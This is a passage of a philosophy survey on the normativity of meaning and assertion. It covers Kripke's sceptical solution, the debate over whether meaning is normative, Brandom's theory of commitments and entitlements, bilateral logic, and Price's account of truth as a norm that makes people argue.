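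On this account, it is a brute fact that people's responses agree. Their agreement gives them grounds for saying that Jones means addition, but it doesn't make 125 the sum of 68 and 57. Whether they could all agree on a wrong answer is a separate question.

Suppose that Robinson Crusoe has been alone on his island since birth. He is inclined to use signs in certain ways and may feel sure that he is using them correctly. But if we consider only his own responses, there is no difference between an answer that seems right to him and one that is right, so the idea of a mistake does not apply. Kripke held that someone who lives alone can still be said to follow rules, because visitors could compare Crusoe's responses with their own and say that he means addition on the same grounds as they would for anyone else.

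Several critics think this underrates Crusoe. Blackburn pointed out that Crusoe can interact with his past self through his earlier signs. He might cut a notch for each day, count the notches twice, get different totals, and go back to find his error. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that a practice needs many occasions but not many people. Blackburn also argued that the community has the same problem as Crusoe. Its dispositions are finite too, so they fit both addition and a function that gives 5 for numbers too large for anyone to add.

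This last point seems right, but it counts against using the community to supply the missing fact. The sceptical solution needs other people only as a source of grounds for correction. But Crusoe's second count can give him grounds for correcting his first, so it isn't clear why they have to come from someone else. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Ahmed (2024) reads the sceptical solution as giving the community no essential role.

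A more serious worry is that the solution undermines itself. Suppose the sentence "Jones means addition" is used for something other than stating a fact, perhaps to recommend her as a bookkeeper. There will still be right and wrong occasions for using it. The sceptic can ask what makes those occasions the right ones, rather than a set that matches them until next year and then differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that treating all such sentences as useful falsehoods leads to the same difficulty, since following a norm of useful speech is also following a rule.

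Hossein Khani objects that agreement in responses does not distinguish speakers from parrots. A trainer can teach a parrot to say "green" when it sees green things and correct it when it says "green" at the wrong time. Hannah Ginsborg tries to explain the difference without assuming that the speaker already grasps a rule. She holds that a speaker is disposed to use a word in a certain way and also takes that way of using it to be appropriate. Miller doubts that anyone could take a use to be appropriate, in the relevant sense, without already thinking that the word has a meaning or a standard of correctness.

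John McDowell rejected the sceptical solution because he thought Wittgenstein had rejected the problem. In the same passage that states the paradox, Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding and says there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". A walker who has learned to go by signposts turns left at one without first interpreting it. McDowell held that the walker is following the sign, and not just reacting to it, because the training introduced him to a custom. This stops the regress of interpretations at its first step. But it won't satisfy someone who wants to know, in terms that don't already mention rules, what distinguishes a custom of turning left at such signs from a bent one.

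### Does meaning tell anyone what to do?

Kripke's sceptic demanded a fact that shows what Jones *ought* to answer. Many philosophers have thought that this demand follows from the nature of meaning. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, gave an argument that critics now call the simple argument. With "horse" as the example, it goes like this:

1. If "horse" means *horse*, it is correct to apply the word to something if and only if it is a horse.
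2. So if "horse" means *horse*, a speaker ought to apply the word to something if and only if it is a horse.

The conclusion is too demanding as it stands, because nobody can apply the word "horse" to every horse. It becomes too weak if it says that speakers ought to apply the word to something *only if* it is a horse, because this implies that nobody has to call a cow a horse but doesn't forbid it. Daniel Whiting proposed that speakers *may* apply the word to something if and only if it is a horse. This forbids calling a cow a horse without requiring speakers to apply the word to every horse.

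Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that a word's meaning determines when its use is correct, but deny that it follows that speakers ought to use the word that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) sets out their objection that "correct" need not express a norm. It may only sort uses of "horse" into true and false ones. A dealer who calls a lame mare sound has said something false, and he ought not to have said it if he owed the buyer the truth. But that obligation comes from his dealings with the buyer, not from the meaning of "sound".

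People can have reasons to use words correctly, but these reasons do not show that meaning is normative. Someone who wants a horse and not a cow has a reason to ask for a horse. Similarly, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to take a coat when it rains, but that does not make rain normative.

Whiting replied that a semantic obligation can exist even when something more important overrides it, such as the need to hide a friend from a murderer. Hattiangadi then asked about cases where nothing important is at stake. If two friends swap tall stories and neither cares what is true, it is hard to see what obligation they are under. Whiting thinks they still break a rule, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen objected that there is no *semantic* reason to criticise such speakers, because they choose their words precisely for what they mean. The dealer, for example, says "sound" because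 he knows exactly what it means, and a buyer who accused him of misusing the word would be making the wrong complaint.

Some normativists therefore look to mistakes about words. If a woman thinks that "arcane" means *ancient* and calls an old temple arcane, her belief about the temple is true, but she has used the wrong word. Glüer and Wikforss can reply that if she regularly uses the word this way, she simply means *ancient* by it. Alan Millar suggested that she has taken on a commitment by joining a practice in which "arcane" has its usual meaning. She can keep the commitment by changing how she uses the word, or end it by leaving the practice. This fits Burge's patient, who accepts his doctor's correction about "arthritis". But the rule he accepts belongs to a practice he shares with the doctor, and it is not obvious that a word needs a shared practice to have meaning.

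### Gibbard and the argument from incompatibility

Allan Gibbard's *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) treats a claim about what someone means as already a claim about which sentences that person ought to accept, rather than trying to derive an "ought" from the word "correct". For example, saying that someone's word "nothing" means *nothing* implies that they ought not to accept both "Snow is white" and "Nothing is white". According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Gibbard takes only the *concept* of meaning to be normative, and the property it picks out could be an ordinary natural one.

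Alex Byrne objected that not every rule about when to utter a word concerns its meaning. A religious sect might require its members to utter a certain blessing at all horses and at nothing else, but the blessing would not therefore mean *horse*. Hattiangadi raised a deeper problem for Gibbard, who explains normative claims by the states of mind they express, which are something like plans. A plan has to be a plan to do one thing and not another, and the sceptic can ask what makes Jones's plan a plan to add.

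Gibbard replied with a comparison from ethics. Someone who thinks that being good consists in being pleasurable explains goodness in natural terms, but the claim that goodness consists in this is still an ethical one. Similarly, there might be a natural explanation of what a plan is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, this is unconvincing because facts about pleasure are available without assuming that they are moral facts, whereas a plan with definite content already has the kind of property that needs explaining. This seems a fair criticism of Gibbard's explanation of meaning, but it doesn't show that claims about meaning lack normative consequences.

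A newer argument for such consequences starts from incompatible sentences. If "The mare is brown all over" were compatible with every other sentence, including "The mare is white all over", a buyer would learn nothing from it. So anyone who means something by a sentence must understand that at least one other sentence is incompatible with it. This understanding gives them a reason not to accept both, and so they ought not to.

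This avoids a problem for norms based on truth. Eighteenth-century speakers might have been unable to follow a rule to call only water "water", since they had no way to tell water from a lookalike. But speakers can always try to avoid pairs of claims that they already understand to be incompatible. This obligation can also give way to a more important one, as Whiting allowed.

The crucial step in the argument is from the incompatibility of two claims to a reason not to accept both. Huw Price imagined a man who sets off to find Fred in the kitchen. Someone tells him that Fred is in the garden. He acknowledges this but says that Fred is in the kitchen, and he keeps walking. It is natural to say that he hasn't understood what he was told. An opponent can agree, but argue that the man has a reason not to accept both claims because they cannot both be true and he wants to avoid a false belief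 about where Fred is. Meaning might then explain only why the claims are incompatible. Defenders answer that the prohibition on accepting both can be a norm of rational belief and also a semantic norm, because anyone who accepts two claims with incompatible meanings violates it, whatever else they want.

Even if the defenders are right, the norm requires only that a speaker's claims be consistent with each other, and a traveller asking about a road needs them to be true. A villager who says that the road is open, and denies everything he knows to be incompatible with that, obeys the norm perfectly even if the bridge has collapsed and the traveller can't get through.

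The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on whether meaning is normative. Part of the dispute may be smaller than it looks, because both sides agree about which applications of "horse" are correct. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only *hypothetical* prescriptions in mind. If Jones wants to keep to what she meant by "plus", she should say 125. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss could accept that much, though the sceptic could still ask them why Jones meant addition and not quaddition. But if the prescriptions are only hypothetical, meaning alone would not oblige anyone to speak truly. Glüer and Wikforss suggest that any rules requiring speakers to say only what they know govern the act of assertion, not the meanings of words.

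## Assertion as taking on commitments

Rules for assertion could still explain what words mean if sentences get their meanings from what speakers do by asserting them. The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed this view in *Making It Explicit* (1994), which comes about as close as any theory of language to describing a contract over sentences. According to Brandom, someone who asserts a sentence licenses other people to repeat the claim and accepts a duty to defend it if challenged. He tries to explain meaning by these licences and duties, without assuming that sentences already have truth conditions.

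### Sellars's three kinds of move

Brandom built on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, for whom the meaning of an expression is its role in a game with rules. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, describes three kinds of move in this game. A player can go from the world into language, as when he sees a dog and says "That's a dog"; from one sentence to another, as from "That's a dog" to "That's an animal"; and from language to action, as when he says "I'll pet the dog now" and does so. On this view, to say that "Hund" means *dog* is to say that the German word plays the role "dog" plays in English.

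Sellars also had an answer to the regress in which each rule needs a further rule to interpret it. Players don't have to think about the rules, because training or natural selection can shape their behaviour to fit the whole system. A child can learn to say "red" in front of red things before she understands any rule about it, as long as her parents understand the rule and correct her.

Gauker points out that Sellars took his examples from people talking to themselves. In one classroom example, a man reaches a mailbox, slaps his forehead and says aloud to himself that he forgot to bring the letters. Brandom turned this solitary speech into a game for several players, who keep track of one another's commitments.

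### A conversation and its scores

A *commitment*, in Brandom's sense, is a claim that a speaker must answer for. *Inferential Roles and Truth* uses the example of someone who asserts that Peter is snoring. She is then also committed to the claim that Peter is asleep, whether or not she has thought about it. She doesn't have to say so, since no one could finish asserting every consequence of every claim. But she has to be ready to defend it, or to take back her original claim if Peter turns out to be awake.

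An *entitlement* is the right to make a claim. A speaker has it if there is good enough reason for the claim. Hearing Peter snore entitles her to say that he is snoring, and so does a report from someone reliable. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A confused person can commit herself to the claims that Peter is snoring and that he is awake, but then she is entitled to neither.

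In 1979 Lewis compared conversation to baseball, and Brandom adopted his idea that the participants keep score. Suppose a traveller asks a villager about the road to the mill, which crosses a bridge, and he says that the road is open. She remembers a carter's report and objects that the bridge is down. The villager answers that he crossed it at dawn. She replies that the carter saw it fall at noon, and he withdraws his claim that the road is open.

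| Move | Traveller's score for the villager | Villager's score for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| He says that the road is open. | Committed to the road's being open, and so to the bridge's standing. Entitled to both, as she has no reason yet to doubt him. | No commitments about the road, but a licence to repeat his claim on his authority. |
| She says that the bridge is down. | Still committed, but he now has to give a reason. | Committed to the bridge's being down, and so to the road's being closed. She has to give a reason too, because her claim is incompatible with his. |
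| He says that he crossed it at dawn. | Also committed to having crossed at dawn, and entitled to that. He hasn't heard about the collapse, so he is entitled to say that the road is open. | Still committed, but not entitled unless she can answer him. |
| She says that the carter saw it fall at noon. | Still committed to the road's being open, but no longer entitled. Still entitled to the claim about dawn. | Committed to the bridge's having fallen at noon, and entitled to that because he trusts the carter. |
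| He takes back his claim about the road. | No longer committed to the road's being open. Still committed and entitled to the claim about dawn. | Unchanged, except that she can no longer repeat his claim on his authority. |

The traveller challenges the villager by making a claim of her own, which she must also be ready to defend. Brandom thought challenges normally work this way. If repeatedly asking "Why?" were enough to remove a speaker's entitlement to a claim, nobody would stay entitled to any claim for long.

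Each speaker keeps his own score, since the conversation, unlike a baseball game, has no official scorer. If the villager thought the carter was a drunk, he would not credit the traveller with any entitlement and would probably stand by his own claim. Their scores would then differ, and the argument would go on.

After the villager's remark about dawn, the traveller thinks he has good reason for his claim, but she doesn't accept it. Brandom describes a similar case in *Why Truth is Not Important in Philosophy*. Someone in a dark room seems to see a candle ten feet away. An onlooker can see that there is an angled mirror in between, and that the real candle is close by, behind a curtain. The onlooker counts the other person as committed to the claim that there is a candle ten feet away, and as entitled to it, but refuses to make the same commitment himself. According to Brandom, the onlooker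 expresses that refusal by saying that the belief is justified but not true.

Treating assertion as a commitment helps explain the case of Pufendorf's villager, who used his words correctly and said what he thought, but was wrong. The traveller has no reason to blame him for dishonesty or carelessness. But he took responsibility for his claim when he made it, so she can expect him to withdraw it once she has shown that the bridge is down.

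### Meaning as a sentence's place among the others

Brandom identifies the meaning of a sentence with its *inferential role*, which consists of the claims that would commit or entitle someone to it, the claims it would commit or entitle them to, and the claims incompatible with it. Asserting "Peter is snoring" commits a speaker to "Peter is asleep". Asserting "The barometer is falling" gives a speaker some entitlement to "It will rain" but doesn't commit them to it, because they can accept that the barometer is falling and reasonably wait to see whether it rains.

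Brandom found the idea in Frege. "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and its passive version have slightly different emphasis, but whatever follows from one, together with other premises, also follows from the other. Frege concluded that they have the same *conceptual content*.

Inferential roles also help to distinguish speakers from parrots, which was a difficulty for Kripke's sceptical solution. A photocell wired to a tape recorder could produce the words "That's red" whenever something red appears, and a piece of iron responds reliably to wet places by rusting. Brandom thinks a person understands "That's red" because she can use it in reasoning. She will infer "That's coloured" from "That's red", and "That's red" from "That's a stoplight", and if she accepts "That's red" she won't also accept "That's green".

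The usual alternative is that understanding a sentence means knowing its truth condition. Brandom asks what this knowledge could be. If it is the belief that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, a person must already understand "snow is white" to have it. If it is a practical ability to recognise when the sentence is true, for most sentences that ability involves inference. For example, someone can show they know what it would take for the Washington Monument to be 555 feet tall by accepting a calculation based on the length of its shadow.

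But not every inference people make with a word seems to belong to its meaning. *Inferential Roles and Truth* notes that people normally leave a snoring person alone because he is asleep. A guest who doesn't know this may behave rudely, but he still knows what "snoring" means. If every accepted inference were part of the word's meaning, any two people with different beliefs about sleepers would mean different things by it, and it would be hard to see how they could disagree about Peter.

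### "True" as a pronoun for sentences

Brandom explains meaning through commitments and entitlements, and gives the word "true" only a modest role. He adapts a theory that Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap published in 1975. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth* explains it by comparison with pronouns. After someone has mentioned James, "he" in "He went to the supermarket" refers to James. Similarly, if the villager says that the road is open and the traveller answers "That's true", she also says that the road is open. Her sentence is a *prosentence*, which takes its content from his sentence as "he" takes its reference from "James".

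The traveller could have avoided "true" by repeating his words, but other sentences need it, just as "If anyone beats his donkey, he is mean" needs a pronoun where a name wouldn't work. Someone can say "Everything the policeman said is true" without knowing what he said. A speaker can also use "true" inside a longer sentence without endorsing anything. If the policeman said that the suspect fell down, then "If what the policeman said is not true, there will be an inquiry" means that there will be an inquiry if the suspect did not fall down.

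The truth schema follows because "'Snow is white' is true" takes its content from "Snow is white", so each holds if and only if the other does. Brandom is therefore a deflationist. He denies that "true" names a property of claims, much as few people would think that "so" names a property in "That is so".

Brandom argues that "true" depends on sentences that already have content, just as a pronoun depends on something else to settle whom it refers to. He concludes that "true" cannot explain how those sentences got their content. He accepts that it can help people *say* what a sentence means. For example, a doctor can explain "The surgeon performed a cholecystectomy" by saying that it is true if the surgeon removed the patient's gall bladder. But this only helps a patient who already understands "removed the patient's gall bladder".

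Brandom also tries to describe the value of truth without using the word. He restates Williams's virtue of sincerity as not asserting what one doesn't believe, and accuracy as paying close attention to the reasons for and against a claim. A familiar objection is that truth must be a real property because true beliefs help people get what they want. Brandom replies that whether a belief helps depends on the person's other beliefs. Someone who correctly believes there are cookies in the cupboard will go hungry if he looks for the cupboard in the wrong room. A tanner who falsely believes that boiling leather with birch bark will tan it may still succeed if he also mistakes an oak for a birch.

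These examples show that a true belief doesn't guarantee success. They are less convincing against the weaker claim that true beliefs usually help. Travellers who get correct directions reach the mill more often than those who don't, even though some will still take a wrong turn.

### A contract that doesn't mention truth

In Lewis's theory, people agree in practice to be truthful in a language whose sentences already have truth conditions, so truth is part of what they agree to. Brandom's speakers only have to treat one another as committed or entitled to claims, and this treatment gives the claims their content. The word "true" comes later, as a convenient way to take up what someone else has said. If this account works, truth is not among the norms that create meaning.

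Brandom had once argued that a theory of language needs truth conditions after all. In Brandom (1976), in *Truth and Assertibility*, the problem is that the conditions in which people may assert two sentences don't always determine when they may assert longer sentences built from them. He compared "I will marry Jane" with "I foresee that I will marry Jane", using "foresee" so broadly that anything which justified saying one would justify saying the other. The two sentences then have the same warranted assertibility. But they behave differently after "if":

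- If I will marry Jane, my bachelor days will end.
- If I foresee that I will marry Jane, my bachelor days will end.

Anyone can assert the conditional about marrying, but asserting the one about foreseeing requires some evidence that the speaker is good at predicting his own future. Brandom developed a suggestion by the British philosopher Michael Dummett and concluded that truth conditions explain the difference.

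His later theory can explain it by incompatibility instead. "Jane will leave me at the altar and I will never see her again" is incompatible with "I will marry Jane", but compatible with the speaker's foreseeing the marriage, since he may be mistaken. So a theory based on commitments can draw on more than one based only on the grounds for asserting a sentence. Brandom also uses this kind of difference to argue for objectivity, because he accepts that asking whether a speaker was entitled to a claim is only one of two ways to assess it.

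*Inferential Roles and Truth* argues that this still leaves out too much, and that any theory of meaning as use has to give truth an explanatory role. It defends a "modest" version of Brandom's approach, in which rules of inference determine truth conditions. On that view, people could still create meanings, including truth conditions, through their practices of giving reasons. The disagreement with Brandom is then about whether one can fully describe meanings without mentioning truth, not about whether people create them.

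### Combinations that are out of bounds

The logicians Greg Restall and David Ripley leave out Brandom's duties to defend claims and licences to repeat them. They consider only what a person has asserted and denied, which is the person's *position*. Some positions are out of bounds, and the simplest example is asserting and denying the same sentence. Restall's "Multiple Conclusions" (2005) uses this idea to explain logical consequence. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is out of bounds to assert all the premises and deny the conclusion.

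For example, suppose the traveller asserts "The bridge is down or the ford is flooded", asserts "The bridge is not down", and denies "The ford is flooded". The norms for two logical words are enough to show that she is out of bounds:

- To assert "not A" is out of bounds in exactly the positions where denying A would be.
- To assert "A or B" is out of bounds if asserting A would be and asserting B would be too.

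Asserting "The bridge is down" would clash with her claim that the bridge is not down, and asserting "The ford is flooded" would clash with her denial of it. Since she can't assert either half in her position, she can't assert the "or" sentence either. "The ford is flooded" therefore follows from her two assertions.

This account also makes Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise less of a problem. Restall's norm rules out accepting the premises of a valid argument while denying its conclusion, but it doesn't require anyone to accept the conclusion. The Tortoise can therefore accept the premises and keep quiet about the conclusion without violating the norm.

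"True" fits in easily, since asserting "'p' is true" has the same standing as asserting p, and the same holds for denying them. The difficulty comes from the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". Asserting it is out of bounds because that amounts to denying that it is true, and so to denying the sentence itself. Denying it is also out of bounds because that amounts to asserting that it is true, and so to asserting the sentence.

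Logicians usually assume that someone whose position is in bounds can always add either an assertion or a denial of any given sentence and stay in bounds. With the liar sentence, that assumption would put every position out of bounds, and everything would follow from everything. Ripley gives up the assumption, which lets him keep the simple rule for "true" and every argument that is valid in ordinary logic, though he can no longer always chain valid arguments together. This suits a social account, since the practice of asserting and denying doesn't obviously guarantee that people can take a side on every sentence.

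Ulf Hlobil and Brandom combined the two approaches in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). They count a position as out of bounds if nobody could be entitled to its combination of commitments. They also allow for everyday reasons, which new information can defeat. If a mare eats well and trots evenly, a buyer has good reason to think she is sound, so he may not accept this evidence and deny the conclusion. But if he learns that the dealer gave her a painkiller that morning, he may deny it. Unlike Restall and Ripley, Hlobil and Brandom therefore let an added assertion bring a position back into bounds, except where the reasons are purely logical. They think people use logical words to state such relations between reasons, as when the buyer says "If she trots evenly, she's sound".

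Hlobil and Brandom also found a close match between this picture and the philosopher Kit Fine's, in which states of the world make sentences true or false. If a position is out of bounds, states that would make its asserted sentences true cannot be combined with states that would make its denied sentences false. This match makes it harder to reject the social account on the grounds that it can't do what truth conditions do. But it doesn't show that the norms come first, because one could equally well start with the states and derive the norms from them.

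### What makes the scorekeepers right?

A norm that rules out certain positions needs a source. Brandom used the regress of rules to argue that norms must exist in what people do before anyone can state them. On his view, people create norms by treating one another's acts as correct or incorrect. In one of his examples, people may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. The others might beat someone who enters without one, or bar him from the next festival. Barring him takes away a right, so it makes sense only where people already recognise other norms.

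People can also punish the wrong person, as when a guard misidentifies a leaf and turns away someone who had the right one. So the norm can't simply be whatever people in fact punish. Brandom says instead that the norm depends on what they would be *correct* to punish. But that is another norm, and one can ask where it comes from. Gideon Rosen raised this difficulty in "Who Makes the Rules Around Here?" (1997).

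In "Making It Implicit" (2003), Hattiangadi argued that Brandom faces the dilemma he used against others. If the norm is a pattern of punishments, past punishments fit many different norms, just as Jones's past answers fit both addition and quaddition. If something else settles which punishments are correct, Brandom has to say what it is without bringing back a rule that people must interpret.

Brandom replies that he never set out to explain norms without appealing to norms. On his view, anyone who asks what a community's norms are is already a scorekeeper, and can only answer by comparing the community's practices with his own. This seems reasonable as an account of how people interpret one another. It is less satisfying as an account of a contract, because it explains how people who already hold each other to norms come to have meanings, but not how creatures without norms could have started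 holding each other to them. Skyrms's signalling models show how such creatures could begin to signal, but they don't explain how norms arise.

It isn't even clear that all of Brandom's basic notions are normative. He compared commitment with obligation and entitlement with permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argued that the comparison fails and that commitment may not be normative. One difference is that a man legally obliged to pay a debt is also permitted to pay it, but a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. The villager is still committed to the road's being open after the traveller has shown that the villager isn't entitled to say so.

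### Is assertion social at all?

Peter Pagin raised a different objection in "Is Assertion Social?" (2004). Any social theory defines assertion by some effect on the relations between people, and Pagin suggested that a speaker could produce the same effect by announcing it. Suppose the villager says, "I hereby undertake to defend the claim that the road is open, and I license you to repeat it." If Brandom is right, the villager has thereby asserted that the road is open, but Pagin thought he hadn't. A student in a debating competition, for example, might make the same announcement about her assigned motion without putting it forward as true.

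Neri Marsili and Mitchell Green defended social accounts against Pagin's test in 2021. One possible reply is that the villager's announcement is closer to an assertion than Pagin allows. A traveller who relied on it and found the bridge down would have much the same complaint as if the villager had simply said that the road was open. The student's audience knows she is only playing a part, so they don't take her to be licensing anyone to rely on the motion outside the hall.

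But Marsili and Green concluded that assertion is only *partly* social, and that it also involves presenting something as true. This is a problem for Brandom, who wants to explain presenting something as true by its social role, as just offering a premise that others may use in their reasoning. The debating student offers premises too, though only for the length of the competition. To exclude her, Brandom needs to say which uses of a premise count as serious without defining them as the ones where people care whether it is true.

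### From sentences to dogs

A game of giving reasons also has to connect with the things people talk about. Gauker doubts that Sellars's rules could distinguish "dog" from "cat". The inference from "That's a dog" to "That's an animal" doesn't distinguish them, because the same inference works for "cat". A rule that lets people call any friendly, furry, yelping animal a dog might include some foxes. There also can't be a rule that anyone looking at a dog in sunlight may call it a dog, because the dog might look like a sheep and the person might only glimpse it.

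Gauker aims these objections at Sellars, and Brandom's version can answer some of them. Brandom's rules can have exceptions. A glimpse can give someone a fairly good reason to say "That's a dog", and a second look can undermine that reason. People can also acquire entitlements from one another. Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech, could repeat what a forester told him about elms and refer any challenge back to the forester.

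Brandom's account of reference to particular things starts with how people replace one name with another. If Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, then anyone committed to "Benjamin Franklin was a printer" is also committed to "The inventor of the lightning rod was a printer". This explains what it is to treat two expressions as standing for the same man, but the theory also needs perception, and reports passed down from people who had met Franklin, to connect either expression with him.

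Gauker's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose people have excellent rules for saying "That's a dog", "That's a horse" and "That's a pig", but the rules let them infer only "How very nice!" from each. They would sort animals correctly and get no use from it. So even a full list of rules wouldn't explain how language helps people cooperate. Brandom could say that these sentences would mean very little, since hardly anything would follow from them. But he would still have to explain why people keep up a practice in which more follows from what they say. Lewis's villagers have an obvious reason to keep up their practice, because it saves them from walking to a dry well.

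## Truth as the norm that makes people argue

The traveller objected when the villager said that the road was open, because she thought that the bridge was down. She could have just gone another way. Brandom makes it a rule of his game that an incompatible claim counts as a challenge, but this leaves open why people would play a game with that rule. Huw Price's answer is that speakers hold one another to a norm of truth as well as to norms of sincerity and justification. Without the norm of truth, he thinks, they would state their opinions and not argue when they disagreed. He set out this view in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), a reply to the philosopher Richard Rorty, who had been replying to another philosopher, Crispin Wright.

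### How truth differs from warrant

Wright's target in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) was deflationism. A deflationist can accept that people criticise assertions made without good grounds, so that warranted assertibility is a norm. But if calling a sentence true is only another way of asserting it, truth doesn't seem to add a second norm. Wright argued that the deflationist's own truth schema shows that it does:

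1. "p" is true if and only if p. This is the truth schema.
2. "Not p" is true if and only if not p. This is the schema applied to "not p".
3. "p" is not true if and only if not p. This follows from line 1.
4. So "not p" is true if and only if "p" is not true. This follows from lines 2 and 3.

Line 4 fails if we replace "true" with "warranted". Nobody has good grounds for saying that the number of trees in Canada is odd, but that doesn't give anyone good grounds for saying that it isn't odd. So truth and warrant are different, even though nobody can pursue them separately, because any reason to think that a sentence is true is also a reason to assert it. Wright concluded that when people call a sentence true, they commend it by a different standard from warrant.

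The four lines show that truth and warrant are different, but they don't by themselves show that truth is a norm, since sentences have many properties that speakers don't care about. Price judged that Paul Horwich, a leading deflationist, had the better of the immediate argument with Wright, but that Wright was right that truth is a norm and that Horwich can't explain it. Price also thought that Wright had not found the right reason for this conclusion.

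### Rorty's challenge and Price's three norms

Rorty, a pragmatist, held that philosophy should ignore any distinction that makes no difference to what people do. Suppose the traveller wants to know whether the bridge is standing. She can question the carter, compare his story with the villager's, or walk down to the river and look. Each of these gives her better grounds for a belief. Once she has done all three, she can't take a further step of aiming at the truth. According to Knowles's reconstruction of the debate in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism* (2026), Rorty accepted that a justified belief might not be true, but thought that nobody could use this distinction to decide what to believe. At most, he thought, it reminds people that they may change their minds later.

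Price accepted Rorty's principle but thought Rorty was wrong to look for the difference truth makes in how someone forms her own beliefs. Price looked instead at how she treats other people who have formed theirs. He stated three norms, each specifying when other people have grounds to censure an assertion.

| Norm | It is incorrect to assert that p if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | the speaker doesn't believe that p | A dealer who knows that a mare is lame says that she is sound. |
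| Personal justification | the speaker lacks adequate grounds of his own for believing that p | A villager who hasn't been near the bridge for a year says that the road is open. |
| Truth | not-p | A villager who crossed the bridge at dawn says that the road is open, but the bridge fell at noon. |

The villager in the last row is sincere and has good grounds, so the traveller's objection can rest only on the third norm. Rorty was right that when she decides what to say herself, she can try to follow the third norm only by saying what she believes on good grounds. But the third norm makes a difference to what she does when someone sincerely and reasonably says the opposite of what she believes.

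### The Mo'ans

To show how much depends on the third norm, Price imagined people who don't have it. He called them the Mo'ans, after the "merely opinionated assertions" (MOAs) they make. They criticise anyone who says something without believing it or having grounds for it, but they never criticise a claim just because they think it is false.

A Mo'an villager says that the road is open, and a Mo'an traveller says that the bridge is down. If each finds the other sincere and reasonable, they have nothing more to discuss. They are like two restaurant customers who order soup and fish, neither of whom thinks that the other has made a mistake. When two Mo'ans agree, they are like customers who order the same dish.

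Giving the Mo'ans a word for "true" would not change this, because people can have the truth schema without having the norm. If their word obeyed the schema, the traveller could use it as Brandom's speakers do, to take up what someone else has said. But if she told the villager "That's not true", she would only be saying that the road isn't open, which is her opinion and not his. The Mo'ans could even follow Wright's four lines without concluding that the traveller or the villager was at fault.

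According to Price, the Mo'ans need a habit of disapproving of people whose assertions they reject and approving of people who agree with them. Once they have this habit, "That's not true" is a criticism, and the villager has a reason to answer it.

Ordinary speakers can also suspend the third norm. The traveller might say "My own opinion is that the bridge is down", which invites the villager to reply that his is different. People often treat questions of taste this way, as cases of faultless disagreement, which Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, describes as disagreement in which neither side has made any kind of mistake. Price takes such exceptions as evidence that the norm usually applies.

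### What people gain from the norm

Price gives the third norm a passive role and an active one. In its passive role, it makes sense of the idea that a sincere, well-supported opinion could still be improved. A Mo'an whose opinions fit together has met every standard she knows. A speaker who accepts the third norm can think that she may be wrong even if she has done everything right, and that her whole community's standards may be wrong too.

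In its active role, the norm gives people a motive to settle their differences. Disagreement brings disapproval, which people can end by reaching agreement. Price wrote that truth is "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another".

Suppose, for example, that two villagers disagree about whether the ford is safe, and finding out would take each of them 1 unit of effort. Neither crosses often, so the answer is worth only 0.5 units to each, though it would be worth a great deal to the rest of the village. Mo'ans in this position would leave the question alone. But if each man also suffers disapproval for as long as they disagree, and ending it is worth 1 unit to him, then settling the question gains him 1.5 units for 1 unit of effort. The norm is then a social contract in the sense used so far, because everyone prefers a village that settles such questions but would rather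 leave the work to somebody else.

On the same figures, giving in would be an easier way for either man to escape the disapproval, since it gains him 1 and loses him nothing. But he would then be saying something he didn't believe or had no grounds for, so the first two norms have to make giving in unattractive too. Disapproval of disagreement rewards any agreement, so it leads people towards better opinions only if they also expect one another to be sincere and to have reasons.

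Price thinks the norm is useful because arguing leads to better opinions on the whole, but he doesn't prove that it does. Knowles complains that Price speaks of cognitive progress without saying much about what it is. The best evidence may come from Wason's card puzzle, which people solved far more often in discussion than alone. Five Mo'ans who chose different cards would have stated their choices without arguing over them. But one person can demonstrate the puzzle's answer to the rest, which isn't possible in many disputes.

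The Mo'ans also need not be as helpless as they seem. A Mo'an traveller can treat the villager's opinion as evidence, as she might treat a barometer reading. If he wants her to arrive safely, he has a reason to tell her when he last crossed the bridge. People with a common interest can exchange information without disapproving of one another. The third norm should therefore make the most difference when people have no immediate interest in getting the same answer.

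### Rorty's two replies

Rorty's first reply was that common interests are enough. On his view, people find fault with a contrary opinion when they have to act together and can't do so until they agree. Two people who prefer different flavours of ice cream don't argue about it, but Rorty said they would if the manufacturers decided to make only one flavour.

Price answered that people also argue about questions on which no joint action depends, as philosophers do. They argue about whether a question matters for cooperation, too, and when they disagree about this, they assume that one of them is wrong.

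Knowles thinks Rorty's reply is better than Price allowed. People often let a disagreement go with a "Whatever", and they pursue some arguments much harder than others. Price's point about disputes over what matters also resembles Bertrand Russell's objection to William James, who had connected truth with usefulness. Russell said it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. A pragmatist can reply that habits of thought are tested by how things go for the people who have them, whether or not anyone first establishes that the habits are useful. Knowles accepts that Price describes existing practice better, but adds that Rorty wanted to change it.

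That last defence gives up Rorty's original challenge, which was that aiming at truth makes no difference to behaviour. If people have to stop having some of their arguments to fit his account, aiming at truth does make a difference. But Price's evidence doesn't show that the habit of arguing began independently of cooperation. People might have learned to argue about bridges and fords because they needed to agree, and then carried the habit over to questions where they didn't.

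Rorty's second reply was that the Mo'ans are impossible. He saw no reason why a stranger would interpret creatures' noises as assertions if the creatures never tried to correct one another. He thought people could switch to the Mo'ans' way of talking only if they already belonged to a culture in which people argued. He also denied that anyone could justify a claim by her own standards without knowing what it was to justify one to others.

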